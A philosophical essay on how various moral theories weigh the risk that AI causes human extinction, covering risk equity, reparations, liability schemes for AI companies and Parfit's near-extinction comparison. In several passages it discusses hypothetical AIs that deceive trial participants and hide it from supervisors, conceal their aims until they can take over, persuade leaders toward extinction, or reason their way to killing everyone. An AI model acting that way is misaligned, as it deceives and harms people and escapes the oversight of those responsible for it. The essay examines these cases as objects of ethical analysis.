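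An egalitarian thinks it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. She cares how a person's situation compares with other people's, whereas a prioritarian cares how badly off that person is. Once everyone is dead, nobody is worse off than anybody else, so concern for equality gives an egalitarian no objection to extinction and makes extinction look better by comparison.

Philosophers call this the levelling-down problem. If a flood destroys the houses of the rich without helping the poor, people become more equal, and someone who values equality for its own sake has to say the flood made things better in one way. Extinction is the most extreme case of levelling down. Most egalitarians also care how well people's lives go, so they would still call extinction a disaster, but because of what people lose rather than because of inequality.

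An egalitarian who compares whole lives has a little more reason to object to extinction. If a girl of five and a man of ninety die on the same day, they have had very unequal lives, and extinction takes away the girl's chance to catch up. But losing her life gives her a much stronger complaint than the inequality does.

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) uses a coin toss to distinguish these views. In the first case, two people both live if the coin lands heads and both die if it lands tails. In the second, heads kills one of them and tails kills the other. In the third, the same person dies however the coin lands. The expected number of deaths is one in every case, so a utilitarian is indifferent between them. So is an ex post prioritarian. An ex ante prioritarian objects only to the third case, because it gives one person no chance of surviving. Someone who dislikes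 unequal outcomes prefers the first case, because the two people either both live or both die.

This preference can be sensible for small groups. Rheinberger and Treich recall the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a family of four who must choose among four planes, one of which is defective. Each has a one-in-four chance of dying whether they fly together or separately. If they take separate planes, one will certainly die and three will grieve, so Schelling thought they should fly together.

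Applied to all of humanity, the same preference favours a 50% risk of extinction over a lottery that is certain to kill exactly half the population. Most people would probably still choose the lottery, even though it would leave about four billion people alive and grieving. This suggests that they do not think equal outcomes matter most.

### Equal risks and larger disasters

People who care more about sharing risks fairly than about equal outcomes may have no objection to AI on that ground. A few companies endanger everyone, but the risk of dying in an extinction is the same for a chief executive as for a farmer. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, also proved that a preference for equal risks has an unwelcome consequence for anyone who judges dangers by the number of deaths. They must prefer a chance of many deaths to the certainty of fewer when the expected number of deaths is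 the same.

Suppose two people face independent risks. If one is certain to die and the other is safe, exactly one person dies. If each has a 50% risk instead, there is a 25% chance that nobody dies, a 50% chance that one person dies and a 25% chance that both do. The expected number of deaths is still one. Let u(0), u(1) and u(2) be the values of no deaths, one death and two deaths. Someone who prefers the equal risks must think that 0.25u(0) + 0.5u(1) + 0.25u(2) is greater than u(1), which means that the average of u(0) and u(2) is greater than u(1). She would therefore prefer a 50% chance of killing both people and a 50% chance of killing nobody to one certain death.

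The same thing happens with smaller risks. If the two people's risks are p + d and p − d, the chance that both die is p² − d², and the chance that neither dies is (1 − p)² − d². Making the risks more equal reduces d, which raises both chances and so widens the spread in the number of deaths. Anyone who prefers equal risks therefore cannot also be averse to catastrophes in the sense of preferring a narrower spread.

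Keeney's proof assumes that the risks are independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* points out that this assumption makes the proof less relevant to real catastrophes, and extends the result to some cases where the risks are connected. In an AI catastrophe, the risks are connected as closely as possible.

The fact that everyone faces the same risk is not by itself a reason to prefer a 10% risk of extinction to eight billion independent 10% risks, or the reverse. But someone whose values depend only on the number of deaths, and who prefers equal risks in Keeney's cases, would have to prefer the risk of extinction because the possible number of deaths is more widely spread. She can avoid this by also valuing fairness between people directly. An ex ante prioritarian does something like that. Adler and colleagues show that she prefers equal risks among equally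 wealthy people without wanting a wider spread of deaths. She does not want a narrower spread either. None of the standard utilitarian and prioritarian methods they examine treats a death as worse because many other people die in the same event.

Surveys are inconclusive about what most people think. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* reports that most respondents preferred the certain death of one unidentified person in a population to an equal and independent risk for each person. They cared more about avoiding catastrophes than about sharing risks equally. But Rheinberger and Treich reviewed many such studies and found more evidence against an aversion to catastrophe than for it. In one of those studies, by Baruch Fischhoff, at least 70% of people preferred a gamble to a fixed number of deaths.

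The answers also depend on the wording. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% chose to save 200 of 600 people for certain when the options were described as lives saved. When the same options were described as deaths, 78% chose the gamble, in which all 600 might die. Most of the studies involve fewer than 1,000 lives, so they provide little evidence about a risk to everyone.

### Sharing one fate

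Fleurbaey (2009) argues in *Assessing risky social situations* that a risk everyone shares equally needs no extra caution. If people will be as well off as each other whatever happens, he thinks the population is like one person taking a risk. When the gamble improves everyone's prospects, he argues, nobody should overrule them for the sake of equality, because no inequality can result. He therefore criticises ex post prioritarianism for being more risk-averse than the people who face the risk. That extra caution lowered the limit from 0.66 to 0.42 for two people with 34 units each.

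However, he does not return to judging each person's prospects separately. A change in the climate might either help people near the poles and hurt those near the equator, or do the reverse, with each outcome much worse overall than no change. If everyone has some chance of benefiting, each person's expected wellbeing may be no lower than before. An ex ante egalitarian would then have to call the change harmless, although she knows the result will be bad.

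Fleurbaey's solution is to find, for each possible outcome, the level of wellbeing that would be just as good if everybody had it, and then take the expected value of these levels. With square roots, wellbeing levels of 4 and 64 are as good as 25 each, because the average of 2 and 8 is 5, and 5² is 25. Success is worth 100 and catastrophe 0, so the gamble is acceptable if 100 × (1 − p) is at least 25, which again means the risk p can be up to 0.75. For the old man and the newborn, judged by their whole lives, the limit would be about 0.57.

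If Fleurbaey is right, the ex post prioritarian's caution is a mistake, and safety advocates lose most of the support she could have given them. But his principle about shared risks applies only when people are equally well off in every outcome, with or without the gamble, and the people with 4 and 64 units are not. The one with 4 gains from the gamble at any risk below 0.96, while the one with 64 gains only if the risk is below 0.36. At a risk of 0.6, they would die together if the AI failed, but the one with 64 has good reason to refuse, so the two are not like one person deciding for herself.

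Fleurbaey also suspects that people would give up almost anything to avoid catastrophes because they worry that a disaster for one generation will endanger the next. He sets this worry aside by assuming a fixed population that already includes any future people who matter. Extinction would prevent those future people from existing, so his argument can show at most that no extra caution is needed for the sake of people now alive.

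## What repairing past injustice implies

Repairing a past injustice requires someone with a claim and someone who can meet it. Extinction would leave neither, so anyone who wants past injustices repaired must also care about survival. Someone who cares only about equality lacks this objection to extinction, because killing everyone would make people equal.

A claim to repair can survive the deaths of the people first involved. A victim's children may inherit her claim, and a state can owe compensation for crimes its officials committed two centuries ago. Extinction would end even these claims, because it would remove the heirs and institutions too.

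This is correct, but it adds little to the objection claimants already have to being killed. A company that owes a woman $50,000 and then kills her has done something far worse to her than failing to pay. To add more, advocates would have to show that extinction also wrongs people it does not kill, or that it ends something larger than a collection of unpaid debts.

### What the living owe the dead

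In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard (2020) argue that even if everyone agreed to bring about humanity's extinction, doing so would wrong the forebears who made great sacrifices for later generations, because it would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. Some other moral views imply that humanity would wrong nobody if everyone agreed to its extinction.

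The main example is a liver transplant. Michael gives part of his liver to a stranger, Jeff, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Michael had no duty to help, but Jeff seems to have wronged him by wasting the gift.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2022), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, is not persuaded. She imagines giving her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will save it for their children's education. She thinks they would not betray her trust by spending it on a new kitchen, because trust requires an agreement and they never made one. The living cannot have made one with the dead either. In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard answer that the neighbours do betray her trust but may be justified, since saving the money would mean giving up something they badly want. On their view, the strength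 of such a duty depends partly on how much more worthwhile fulfilling it would make the original sacrifice, and partly on how much the person who has it would have to give up.

Finneron-Burns also objects that they assume people can benefit from being brought into existence. They reply that many people alive today would never have been born if there had been a nuclear war, so averting one did not make these people better off than they would otherwise have been. Yet it seems right for them to be grateful to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who disobeyed orders during a false alarm.

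If Kaczmarek and Beard are right, a company that risks causing human extinction also risks wronging people who are already dead. But their account covers people who went beyond their duty for the sake of others, whereas repair concerns wrongs. Enslaved people did not volunteer, so the account is least suited to the dead who have the greatest grievances. It also requires little of living victims. A woman who let her compensation go to safety research would be making a sacrifice of her own, and the duty weakens as the sacrifice it requires grows.

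### Unfinished business

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote in 1978 that it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped soon, partly because some of its long-term endeavours are incomplete. In *Unfinished Business* (2023), Knutzen develops this thought by comparing science to a relay race that lasts many lifetimes. Later generations can come closer to its goal of understanding nature, and earlier generations share in the achievement. Art may have no such goal, in which case people can continue it but never complete it.

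Parfit mentioned progress towards a just world community as one of the things some people would most regret losing if humanity ended. Knutzen does not think justice is unfinished business that gives us reason to keep the species going, although past injustice does give us reason to make amends. Similarly, we should feed hungry people if there are any, but nobody thinks humanity should continue so that it can feed them. By contrast, the chance to find out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason to continue.

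Knutzen is right that repair is a poor reason for having more generations. Nobody would have a child in order to have someone to compensate. But a debtor also has a duty not to destroy his ability to pay. A man who owes his sister money wrongs her by burning his savings, even though the debt gives him no reason to want to live to 100. Similarly, unrepaired injustices are a reason for those who owe repair and those who are owed it to survive until the repair is complete. This is an argument against killing everyone in the next few decades, but it would lapse if nothing more were owed.

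### Repair that lasts

In *Reconsidering Reparations*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò gives a better reason to connect repair with future dangers. He thinks reparations for slavery and colonialism should aim to build a just world, which he calls the constructive view. Other accounts focus on punishing the guilty or mending relationships, and governments often use them to defend a single payment or apology that a later government can reverse. Táíwò wants repair to include protecting what it achieves. Since climate change threatens to overwhelm what campaigners for racial justice have won, he argues that they should also fight for climate justice.

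Safety advocates could borrow Táíwò's argument, although it is not about AI, since a superintelligence that killed everyone would wipe out every gain. But the argument fits AI less well than it fits climate change. Táíwò and two colleagues found that the states most vulnerable to climate change are former colonies and the least vulnerable are former colonisers, according to a review of *Reconsidering Reparations* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. Climate change therefore deepens an old injustice, whereas extinction would kill the descendants of both groups. The descendants of the colonised, however, have much less say over whether companies take the risk.

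Táíwò also argues against neglecting present claims for the sake of the future. He writes that direct payments and reconciliation "must retain their central importance". Someone who accepts his view would want both to prevent a catastrophe and to pay claimants now.

### Whether payment can wait

Every human project needs survivors, so the advocates' argument cannot show that repair in particular should wait. A company that still has money for advertising cannot cite the danger as a reason to postpone paying what it owes the people it has harmed.

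Some of those people will die before they are compensated. Suppose 3% of the claimants die each year. If the company waits 20 years for AI to become safe, 46% of them will have died unpaid. Their heirs may get the money, but that does not repair the wrong to the people who suffered it.

A high risk of extinction may even be a reason to pay sooner. If Hubinger of Anthropic is right about the danger, a claimant who has to wait ten years faces more than a 10% chance that extinction will prevent her from ever being paid.

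Waiting could improve her chance of receiving the money only if the debtor used it to reduce the risk of extinction. If she has a 2% chance of dying from other causes during the delay, the spending would have to lower the risk of extinction by about two percentage points to make up for that. Her $50,000 would not lower the risk nearly that much, although the pooled debts of a large company might. She would care more about staying alive than about the money, but the money is hers and nobody has asked her how she wants to spend it. A builder who owes a customer for a leaking roof cannot buy her a smoke alarm instead, even if the alarm is more likely to save her life.

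Emergencies sometimes change what people may do. Táíwò cites the American case Vincent v. Lake Erie, in which an owner tied his boat to a dock during a storm and the boat damaged the dock. People wouldn't ordinarily blame the owner, but he still had to pay for the damage. By the same reasoning, a government that needed every dollar to deflect an asteroid might be justified in paying its debts a year late, but it would still owe the money, and probably something for the delay.

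An AI company has a weaker excuse than the boat owner because it is helping to cause the danger. A man who set fire to his own workshop cannot refuse to pay for a neighbour's fence he broke last year because he needs the money for hoses. The company could also reduce the danger more cheaply by no longer building the system that creates it.

### A father's claim against OpenAI

Charbel Habib, of Rabieh, Lebanon, is suing OpenAI over the death of his son Mathias. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes Mathias as a religious 15-year-old who liked art and photography and made peace among his friends. His father believes ChatGPT led Mathias to think that someone with his character was bound to suffer. The suit alleges that dark philosophical discussions with the chatbot led him to take his own life, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins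 San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The case is one of 33 coordinated cases against the company.

Tech Justice Law (2026), which filed the suit in October, alleges that OpenAI was negligent. OpenAI says it wants to protect people in distress. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), about an earlier case, quotes the company as saying that its "top priority is making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse".

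Suppose that Habib proves his case. On a corrective view, OpenAI must first stop doing whatever contributed to his son's death, so that it does not wrong other families. It must also repair the wrong to Habib's family. The company cannot bring back his son, but it can admit what it did and compensate the family. In a related suit over the death of a user named Amaurie, Tech Justice Law asks for both damages and an injunction, a court order requiring the company to change its conduct.

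If OpenAI is also creating a risk of extinction, it has a further duty to stop, and correcting one wrong would not make up for the other. It would still owe Habib just as much if it spent a billion dollars on safety research, and compensating him in full would not entitle it to endanger him and everyone else.

Someone who goes by expected value could disagree. She would think it a mistake to pay Habib if the same money would save more lives when spent on safety research, unless paying him made companies more careful or had some other good effect. She would treat him as one of billions of possible recipients, whereas on the corrective view he has a claim on this company that the others lack.

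The company may not keep building powerful AI to earn the money it owes, because doing so would endanger the people it owes, including Habib. Similarly, a man may not rob a bank to pay for a car he has wrecked. If stopping left the company unable to pay everyone, it should sell what it has and pay as much as it can.

### A remedy before the catastrophe

Corrective justice gives less guidance before anyone has suffered a loss, because there is nothing yet to repair. It can still require people who create risks to make sure they could pay for the harm. This is one reason to make drivers carry insurance. Lawyers call someone "judgment-proof" if he lacks the assets to compensate his victims fully. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that such a person has no interest in buying insurance voluntarily, and that compulsory premiums make him pay for expected losses in advance.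 Every company is judgment-proof against extinction because nobody would be left to compensate, so any remedy has to come earlier.

The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes that courts charge for the risk when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The AI cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation would be $10 million.

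But the accident also shows that the company released an AI that was willing to deceive people, and such an AI might have waited until it could do far more damage. Suppose the jury finds that releasing it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm is $2 billion. Weil would have the company pay this as punitive damages, which go beyond what the victims lost. Each of the 100 people would receive another $20 million.

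Weil admits that American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to set them at a high multiple of the compensation. In his example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. He answers the objection that juries cannot estimate such risks by arguing that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate, and that a jury at least knows how one system has failed.

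Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that the threat of these awards would make companies much safer. Accidents related to a catastrophe may be hard to find, and courts would make very different guesses about the risk. A company might decide that good lawyers are a better investment than safety research.

A smaller accident may also never come first. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil accepts that his proposal would not work for catastrophes that are unlikely to be preceded by one. An AI clever enough to hide its aims until it could take over would be the most dangerous kind and the least likely to lead to a lawsuit beforehand. In an online discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also concedes that companies might work hard to prevent the smaller accidents without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. He would therefore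 base damages heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk.

Extinction raises a further difficulty, because the harm would be much greater than $1 trillion. If we value each of eight billion lives at $10 million, the loss is $80 quadrillion. A 0.2% chance of extinction then has an expected loss of $160 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. A company worth $1 trillion could pay for a risk of at most one in 80,000, so punitive damages for any larger risk would be uncollectable too.

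Weil also wants to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, with larger policies for more dangerous systems. A company could release its system only if it could afford a policy or had enough capital to cover itself. The requirement would stop a reckless company if insurers feared large damages awards after small accidents. But an insurer would never have to pay a claim for extinction, so it would have little reason to charge for that risk if a smaller accident was unlikely to happen first.

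Even where Weil's proposal works, it is better at deterring companies than at repairing wrongs. The 100 people in the trial would receive $2 billion for a danger that everyone else faced too. If the company instead split the money among all eight billion people, each would get 25 cents. Victims with equally terrible losses could also receive very different amounts. Families in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are suing OpenAI over a school shooting in February 2026, claiming that the company failed to tell the authorities about the shooter after her account had been flagged for planning gun violence (Michigan Public 2026). If they won, they might get no extra damages under the proposal, because a failure to call the police may reveal little about the danger of extinction. A family with an equal loss could get extra damages if its case revealed more about that danger.

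Trout would instead make developers pay the government a fee before each large training run, without waiting for an accident. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk in regular surveys. To encourage honesty, experts would earn rewards for answers that were more common than respondents had predicted. The government would use the fees to help pay for safety research.

This would be a better way to charge for the risk, but it has even less to do with repair, since the money would not go to anyone the company had wronged. Both schemes also set a price based on expected harm, and a company that paid it could go ahead. Someone who thinks the company has no right to take the risk would want a court to forbid the launch. To justify that, she would have to argue that imposing the risk is itself wrong, because there would not yet be any harm to repair.

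## Whether extinction is worse than killing almost everyone

A catastrophe that killed 99% of people would leave some claimants alive, and perhaps a court to hear their claims. Many people who prioritize preventing extinction think the remaining 1% matter for a much more important reason.

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He ranked them in that order, from best to worst, and asked which of the two differences is greater (Schubert 2018, *Psychology of existential risk*). He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and near-extinction. He thought the difference between near-extinction and extinction was far greater because, as The Psychologist explains, civilisation could continue for millions of years if even a tiny fraction of people survived.

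### Counting the people who would never be born

With eight billion people alive, the war that kills 99% causes 7.92 billion deaths, and killing everyone causes another 80 million. If only deaths count, those additional deaths make up about a hundredth of the total harm.

Counting future lives reverses this. Suppose that the survivors of near-extinction would recover and that humanity would then have Bostrom's ten quadrillion future people. Killing the last 1% would prevent all those lives, making it more than a million times as bad as killing the first 99%. If recovery is certain, killing the last 1% is still worse whenever future births would exceed 7.84 billion, which is less than today's population.

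It matters more whether the survivors would recover. Let r be the probability that they would, and F the number of people who would live afterwards if they did. Killing the first 99% causes 7.92 billion deaths and the loss of an expected (1 − r)F future lives. Killing the survivors too causes another 80 million deaths and the loss of an expected rF future lives. When F is very large, killing the survivors is worse than killing the first 99% only if r is above about one-half. If the survivors would probably die out anyway, even a longtermist should think that the war did most of its damage by killing the first 99%.

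The difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone may matter less for AI than for nuclear war. Survivors can start planting crops after a war ends, but an AI that had killed 99% of people to take control would still be there and might never let the rest rebuild.

The calculation also assumes that something is lost when a person who would have been happy is never born. Total utilitarians accept this, and so do prioritarians who add up weighted wellbeing over everyone who ever lives. People who hold a person-affecting view reject it, because they think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist, which excludes people who are never born. For them, the last step is worse only because 80 million more people die.

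Strict contractualists may see even less difference. The strongest objection to either war is one person's objection to being killed. If the first war killed people at random, each person's chance of dying would rise only from 99% to 100% in the second.

### Whether the unborn can object

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, make existing people suffer pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two as reasons.

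Scanlon lets people reject a principle only on their own behalf, so the loss of civilisation doesn't count in itself. It would be sad if nobody ever played Bach again, but a contractualist can count this against a principle only if it makes some person's life worse.

Finneron-Burns excludes people who are never created because they bear no burden. If we decide not to have a child, there is no child whose interests we have ignored. She thinks existing is a precondition for having interests, not itself an interest. She also worries that if possible people could object to not being created, almost everything we do would be wrong, since everyday acts affect who is born.

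Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that contractualists can include the unborn. They borrow an idea from Parfit's last paper, that coming into existence can be good for someone even though it is not better for her than never existing. Someone who prevents her birth fails to benefit her without burdening her, and they see no reason why only burdens should justify an objection. They add that if a child's life would be nothing but wretched, that surely counts against creating her, so what happens to people because they exist can matter morally.

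Finneron-Burns could answer that the wretched child will exist and can complain, whereas a happy child who is never born cannot. Beard and Kaczmarek ask us to consider the happy child in the outcome where she exists and is glad to. They suggest that the claims of existing people could take priority over hers, to avoid implying that everyday acts are wrong. They concede that none of this forces a contractualist to change her mind.

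Even if unborn people have claims, contractualists do not reach anything like Parfit's conclusion. They compare claims one at a time, so ten quadrillion unborn people have no stronger an objection than one. If existing people's claims also take priority, a dying patient's claim to a cure this year could outweigh that objection. To agree with Parfit, a contractualist would have to admit the claims of the unborn and also add them up, but contractualism was meant to avoid aggregation.

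### Valuing humanity for its own sake

Johann Frick, who defended the riskier vaccine, offers a reason to preserve humanity that does not depend on the unborn. He thinks humanity has "final value", meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. According to Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’*, he finds this value in our capacities for complex language, moral reasoning, art and science, and in our sense of history. On his view, we should respond to this value by cherishing and protecting humanity, which does not require us to create as many people as possible.

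This fits how people think about some decisions. Frick uses an example from John Broome: when governments decide how much to spend on safer roads, they ignore the wellbeing of the descendants of the people saved. If happy future lives counted in the usual way, those descendants would matter more than the people saved. Beard and Kaczmarek suspect that governments ignore them because nobody knows what their lives will be like. But they note that we consider future people when we can predict how we will affect them, for example in research on genetic disease.

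Finneron-Burns objects that humanity lasts only if new people replace those who die, just as a forest lasts only if new trees replace the old ones. By contrast, we can protect the Great Sphinx without building more sphinxes. Frick can accept this point, because wanting enough new people to keep humanity going is still different from wanting as many as possible.

Her other examples are more relevant to Parfit's comparison. In one, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can never rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. The species survives in both cases, but most of what Frick values is gone. Finneron-Burns adds that people might lose their intelligence by depending too much on technology, so AI could conceivably cause a similar loss without killing anyone.

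For someone who agrees with Frick, then, it matters most whether humanity can still flourish after a catastrophe. If it could flourish after near-extinction, extinction would be worse by more than 80 million deaths. But it is hard to say how much worse, because there is no obvious way to convert the value of humanity into a number of lives.

### Killing everyone and dying out

Going extinct is a process in which people may suffer and die, and being extinct is the state that follows, when nobody is left. Finneron-Burns's contractualist can object only to the process. Parfit and Frick think the absence of people afterwards would also be bad, while a few pessimists think it would be an improvement.

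Nearly all of these views would condemn an AI killing everyone with a painful virus. David Benatar thinks it would be better if humans died out, but he wants this to happen by people having no more children, and he opposes killing them.

Suppose instead that the AI killed everyone instantly while they slept. They would suffer no pain or trauma but would still lose the rest of their lives, so most contractualists and believers in rights would object almost as strongly. Someone who agrees with Epicurus that death does not harm the person who dies would find it harder to say what was wrong.

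People disagree much more deeply about a chosen extinction, in which everyone freely decides not to have children and the last person dies of old age about 120 years from now. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Finneron-Burns finds no obvious objection to it, as long as it does not harm the people alive at the time. That condition would be hard to meet, because the last generation would grow old with nobody young to look after them.

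Others find reasons to prolong the species even then. Kaczmarek and Beard defend a duty to our forebears. The philosopher Toby Handfield thinks the strongest reasons are the attachments and projects that the last few generations will have. He expects impartial reasons to shift over time and eventually favour ending the species.

An AI might persuade people to choose extinction, even though AI companies are not asking anyone to choose it. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, suggests that a very persuasive AI might need to convince only a small group of leaders, who could then persuade or coerce everybody else. He thinks the result could be a tragedy even if people in some sense agreed to it, as a suicide can be when mental illness or social pressure influenced the decision. A contractualist who accepts voluntary extinction must therefore decide how much persuasion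 is compatible with a free choice.

### Moral rules that favour an empty future

D'Alessandro discusses this because he doubts that teaching an AI morality would make it safe. He argues that some of the rules against harming people in deontology, which judges acts mainly by duties and permissions rather than by how good their results are, favour having no future people at all. Deontology looks like a promising morality to teach an AI because it usually includes strong rules of this kind.

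Like the paralysis argument, his main argument starts from the common belief that only a much larger benefit can justify a harm. Anyone who has a child creates someone who will feel both pleasure and pain. If causing the child pain counts as harming her, and causing her pleasure counts as benefiting her, then having her is wrong unless the pleasure is much greater than the pain.

Suppose harms count ten times as much as benefits, and a child's life will contain 70 units of pleasure and 10 of pain. The pain then counts for 100 and outweighs the pleasure, although most people would call this a good life. If harms count only twice as much, the pain counts for 20 and the parents may have the child. D'Alessandro considers lowering the weight, but warns that the closer it gets to one, the more the theory resembles consequentialism.

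He describes another version for people who think it is wrong to impose serious harm on someone without her consent. Every life includes some serious harm, and nobody can consent to being born, but people who choose not to have a child violate nobody's rights.

An AI with these beliefs would not necessarily kill people, because most deontologists think we must avoid doing wrong ourselves, even if others then do more of it. But some philosophers think we may do a smaller wrong now to prevent ourselves from doing a larger one later. An AI that accepted this, and expected people to use it to help create at least 10²³ new beings, might decide to kill the roughly 10¹⁰ people now alive before they could do so.

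D'Alessandro expects that most people would change their moral theory if they found that it allowed extinction, but he worries that an AI would not. He does not accuse deontologists of wanting extinction.

His arguments leave part of the convergence claim intact. Someone who accepted them and thought only about her own duties would still condemn a company that risked killing everyone, since her rules also protect people who are already alive. But she could not say that extinction is especially bad because it prevents future generations. She would think that the survivors of near-extinction would wrong their children by having them, so she would see at least one advantage in no one surviving.

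Few people will go that far. Harms are usually given extra weight because one person suffers for another's benefit, but here the same child has both the pain and the pleasure. She has not agreed to this, but neither has a baby whose parents agree to an operation. Opponents of having children can answer that the operation protects the baby from something worse, whereas a child who is never conceived needs no protection. That difference is real, but most people will be more confident that having a child can be right than that every parent does their child an injustice.

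D'Alessandro also criticises people who do not think that numbers matter. Some of them would decide whom to save by tossing a coin weighted by the number of people on each side. He calculates that in a choice between extinction and losing half the population, the odds against extinction would be only two to one. This criticism seems unfair. Everyone who would die if half the population were lost would also die in an extinction, so nobody has a reason to prefer extinction, and the other half have a strong reason to oppose it. The coin is therefore not needed, because no claims compete. For the same reason, even someone who refuses to add up claims can choose the war that kills 99% over the one that kills everyone.

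### Testing Parfit's prediction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess that most people would disagree with him. They replaced his nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll from 99% of people to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible.

Participants first ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. Those participants then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. In the British group that got the plain question, only 50 of 213 people (23%) chose the second.

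Other participants answered altered versions. One was about zebras instead of people, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the last, humanity would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression unless everyone died. The researchers repeated the experiment with Americans. They also gave the unaltered version and the last version to Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

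| Share who thought the last step was worse | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | | |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

All the changes raised the share among the British public. Among Americans, the increase for sterility was small enough to be due to chance.

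Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to agree with Parfit, so the researchers suggest that more people might agree if they thought harder about it.

That may be right, but the reminder also drew participants' attention to a particular consideration, and some may have given the answer they thought was wanted. Half of the British participants and most of the Americans still thought that the first 80% of deaths mattered more. They may have believed that killing billions of people is worse than preventing future people from existing, as someone with a person-affecting view would. The most persuasive version also described a far better future than most people expect. In a separate study of 183 Americans, the average participant expected the future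 to be about as good as the present.

When the victims were zebras, more people seem to have cared about losing the species itself, since hardly anyone can have been adding up the happiness of future zebras. That concern is closer to Frick's view than to Parfit's calculation.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction in the next century would be bad. Most of the others thought it would be neither good nor bad. Americans who were given a list of possible reasons why it would be bad gave the highest ratings to the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died.

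So people recognise reasons besides the deaths that extinction would be bad when someone lists them, but they do not conclude that it matters more than everything else. When Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight problems, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

### How other dangers compare

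Someone may be sure that humanity's survival is good without knowing how much weight to give it. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that this weight may depend on exactly how good survival is.

Suppose there is a 1% risk that AI will kill all eight billion people. There is also a risk that terrorists will use AI to design a virus that kills 80% of people, after which the survivors would recover. If only deaths matter, the two risks are equally bad when the virus has a probability of 1.25%, because each then causes 80 million expected deaths. If the end of humanity is a further loss, as bad as all eight billion deaths, the risks are equally bad when the virus has a probability of 2.5%. If we also count the loss of ten quadrillion future lives, the 1% risk of extinction is worse even if the virus is certain.

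The same applies to helping people who are in trouble now. If only existing people count, a malaria programme that would save 9,000 of them is better than spending the same money to reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million. If ten quadrillion future people count too, reducing the risk is better than any malaria programme. AlgorithmWatch complained about this kind of result, and people who reject Parfit's view of the last step can avoid it.

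People who don't count the unborn still have good reason to worry about extinction if it is likely. If Hubinger is right that the risk is above 10%, the expected number of deaths among people alive today is more than 800 million, which is far worse than anything AI is doing to people now. Counting the unborn matters most when the risk is tiny, or when the money available would reduce it only slightly.

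## Why condemning the risk does not mean ranking its reduction first

Most people who could help to reduce extinction risk did not create it, and their money would reduce it only slightly. Arthur, the philanthropist choosing between saving ten dying patients and funding AI security research, is one of them. The research would cut the risk of death for each of a country's 100 million people from one in a million to one in two million, which would save 50 lives in expectation, compared with the ten patients.

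Curran argues that anyone who doubts that small claims add up should conclude that Arthur must treat the patients rather than fund the research. She assumes that future people have claims to help just as living people do, but finds that each has only a very weak claim to work on distant catastrophes. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, also disputes that longtermism fits most plausible moral theories.

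### The patients and the citizens

An ex ante view judges each person's claim by how much an option improves their prospects. The treatment raises a patient's chance of survival by almost 100 percentage points, while the research raises each citizen's chance by 0.00005 of a percentage point. The patient's claim is about two million times as strong, so someone who compares claims one pair at a time must choose the treatment, even if it would save only one patient.

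Curran thinks partial aggregation does not help the citizens, because their claims are too weak to be relevant to a patient's. Just as Harry had to cross the road to save the choking child, a citizen would have to accept a risk of five in ten million rather than let a patient die. She adds that nobody would experience the sum of 100 million tiny changes in people's prospects.

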